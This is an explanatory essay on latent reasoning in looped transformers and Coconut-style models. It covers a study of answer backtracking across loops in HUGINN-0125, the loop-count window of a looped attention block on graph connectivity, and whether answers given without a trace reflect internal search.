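Coconut feeds a vector into the next position in the sequence, whereas a looped transformer runs the same layers again at the same position. HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter language model, has a block of four layers that users can repeat as many times as they choose. Because it was trained with random numbers of repeats, the model can turn its state into an answer after any repeat.

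Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, used this to follow the model's answers over 30 loops on 260 multiple-choice questions. On a question about how starfish are classified, the leading answer was first "fish" and later "echinoderm". They counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three loops in a row, and then another led for at least three and was the final answer.

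Backtracking happened in 32% of cases, and accuracy in those cases was 34% higher than in the rest. The 34% must be a relative difference. About 52% of the backtracking cases ended on the right answer, so a gap of 34 percentage points would put the rest at 18%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A relative difference puts them at about 39%. In 72% of the answer changes, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question.

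We can't conclude from those numbers that changing its answer made the model more accurate. The model may simply have changed its answer on questions where a plausible wrong answer competed with a fact it had learned. Almost half of the changes also ended in a wrong answer.

Cui and Ye also found that the model took 54% more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. (Their abstract says that easier options shorten the exploration by 54%, but the same figures give a reduction of 35%.) This shows that the model's belief takes longer to settle on harder questions, which would also happen if the model were gradually weighing evidence instead of searching.

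The task can't show much about graph search, because all four options are in the prompt and there are no edges to follow, dead ends or earlier nodes to return to. "Backtracking" here means only that one option overtakes another. Showing backtracking in the usual sense would require a graph with known dead ends and evidence that the states between loops move through its nodes in a legal order. The study does show that later loops can replace the option that was leading after earlier ones, which any internal search would need to do.

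### A block that learns to search and then overshoots

*Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (October 2026) tests its looped attention block on connectivity in undirected graphs, a task with a definite algorithm. The block keeps a table with a row for each node. At first, each row spreads its node's weight over that node and its neighbours. Each loop multiplies three copies of the table together, which triples the distance covered. The same tripling gives an ordinary simplified transformer its limit of 3^L.

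The block was trained with three loops on graphs made of separate four-node paths. When run for six loops, it labelled every pair correctly on two separate 16-node paths, with no further training. With too few loops it missed connections, and with too many it wrongly labelled nodes on different paths as connected.

Three loops cover 27 edges, more than the 15 in a 16-node path. But little weight reaches the far end at first, and the model classifies two nodes as connected only if their shared weight passes a threshold. The weight must first even out along the path, which takes six loops, or 729 steps of spreading.

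The upper limit comes from a small flaw that training builds in. On the four-node paths, three loops leave the weight slightly uneven, so the block's answers are slightly off. Training makes up for this by blending in a little of a uniform table, in which every pair of nodes looks equally connected. After t loops, the table is

H_t = E + γ^((3^t − 1)/2) (P^(3^t) − E)

where P is the starting table, E is the uniform one, and γ is a number that training sets just below 1. The term in brackets holds everything the model knows about the graph. Its strength shrinks with each loop because the exponent on γ roughly triples.

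The paper's theory gives a γ of about 0.99998 for this experiment. At that value, the graph's part of the table keeps 99% of its strength after six loops, 61% after ten and 22% after eleven. Two separate 16-node paths start to look connected when that strength drops below a third, so the block should work for six to ten loops.

Training with more loops leaves a smaller error and brings γ closer to 1, which widens the window. But more loops can also make training much harder. From one set of starting weights, models trained with up to four loops reached the best solution, while those with six or eight hardly improved. The theory covers a simplified block without softmax or a feed-forward part, so the exact window for an ordinary transformer may differ.

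Looping does not in itself impose an upper limit on the number of loops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives a hand-built, one-layer looped transformer for reachability. It resets every entry of its reachability table to 0 or 1 after each loop, so small errors can't build up, and once it has found every connection, more loops change nothing. Five loops are enough for any 16-node graph. The trained block has no such reset, so its slight bias grows with each loop.

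### The same search, a shorter one or a guess

The looped block comes closest to moving an algorithm into the model intact. It learned to spread information by repeated multiplication, and it still does this beyond what it was trained on, though with a known fault. The shortened Countdown traces also preserve the algorithm, but the model still writes out most of the steps.

The Coconut models trained from scratch search internally, although their training text contained no search. They learned from single correct paths, yet their thoughts spread over several branches. This is stronger evidence for internal search than anything in Dualformer, whose shorter traces may record a more efficient A\* search or some other process that visits similar cells.

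It is safest to call the answers that Dualformer gives without a trace, those of the fine-tuned Coconut models, and the Countdown model's first answers after reinforcement learning guesses, though some may be more than that. Finding an optimal path in 80% of large mazes, or scoring 99% on ProsQA in effectively one forward pass, could well involve a search across the layers, such as path merging. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues examined the thoughts, and Su and colleagues the written output, but neither study traced how the layers reached the answer.
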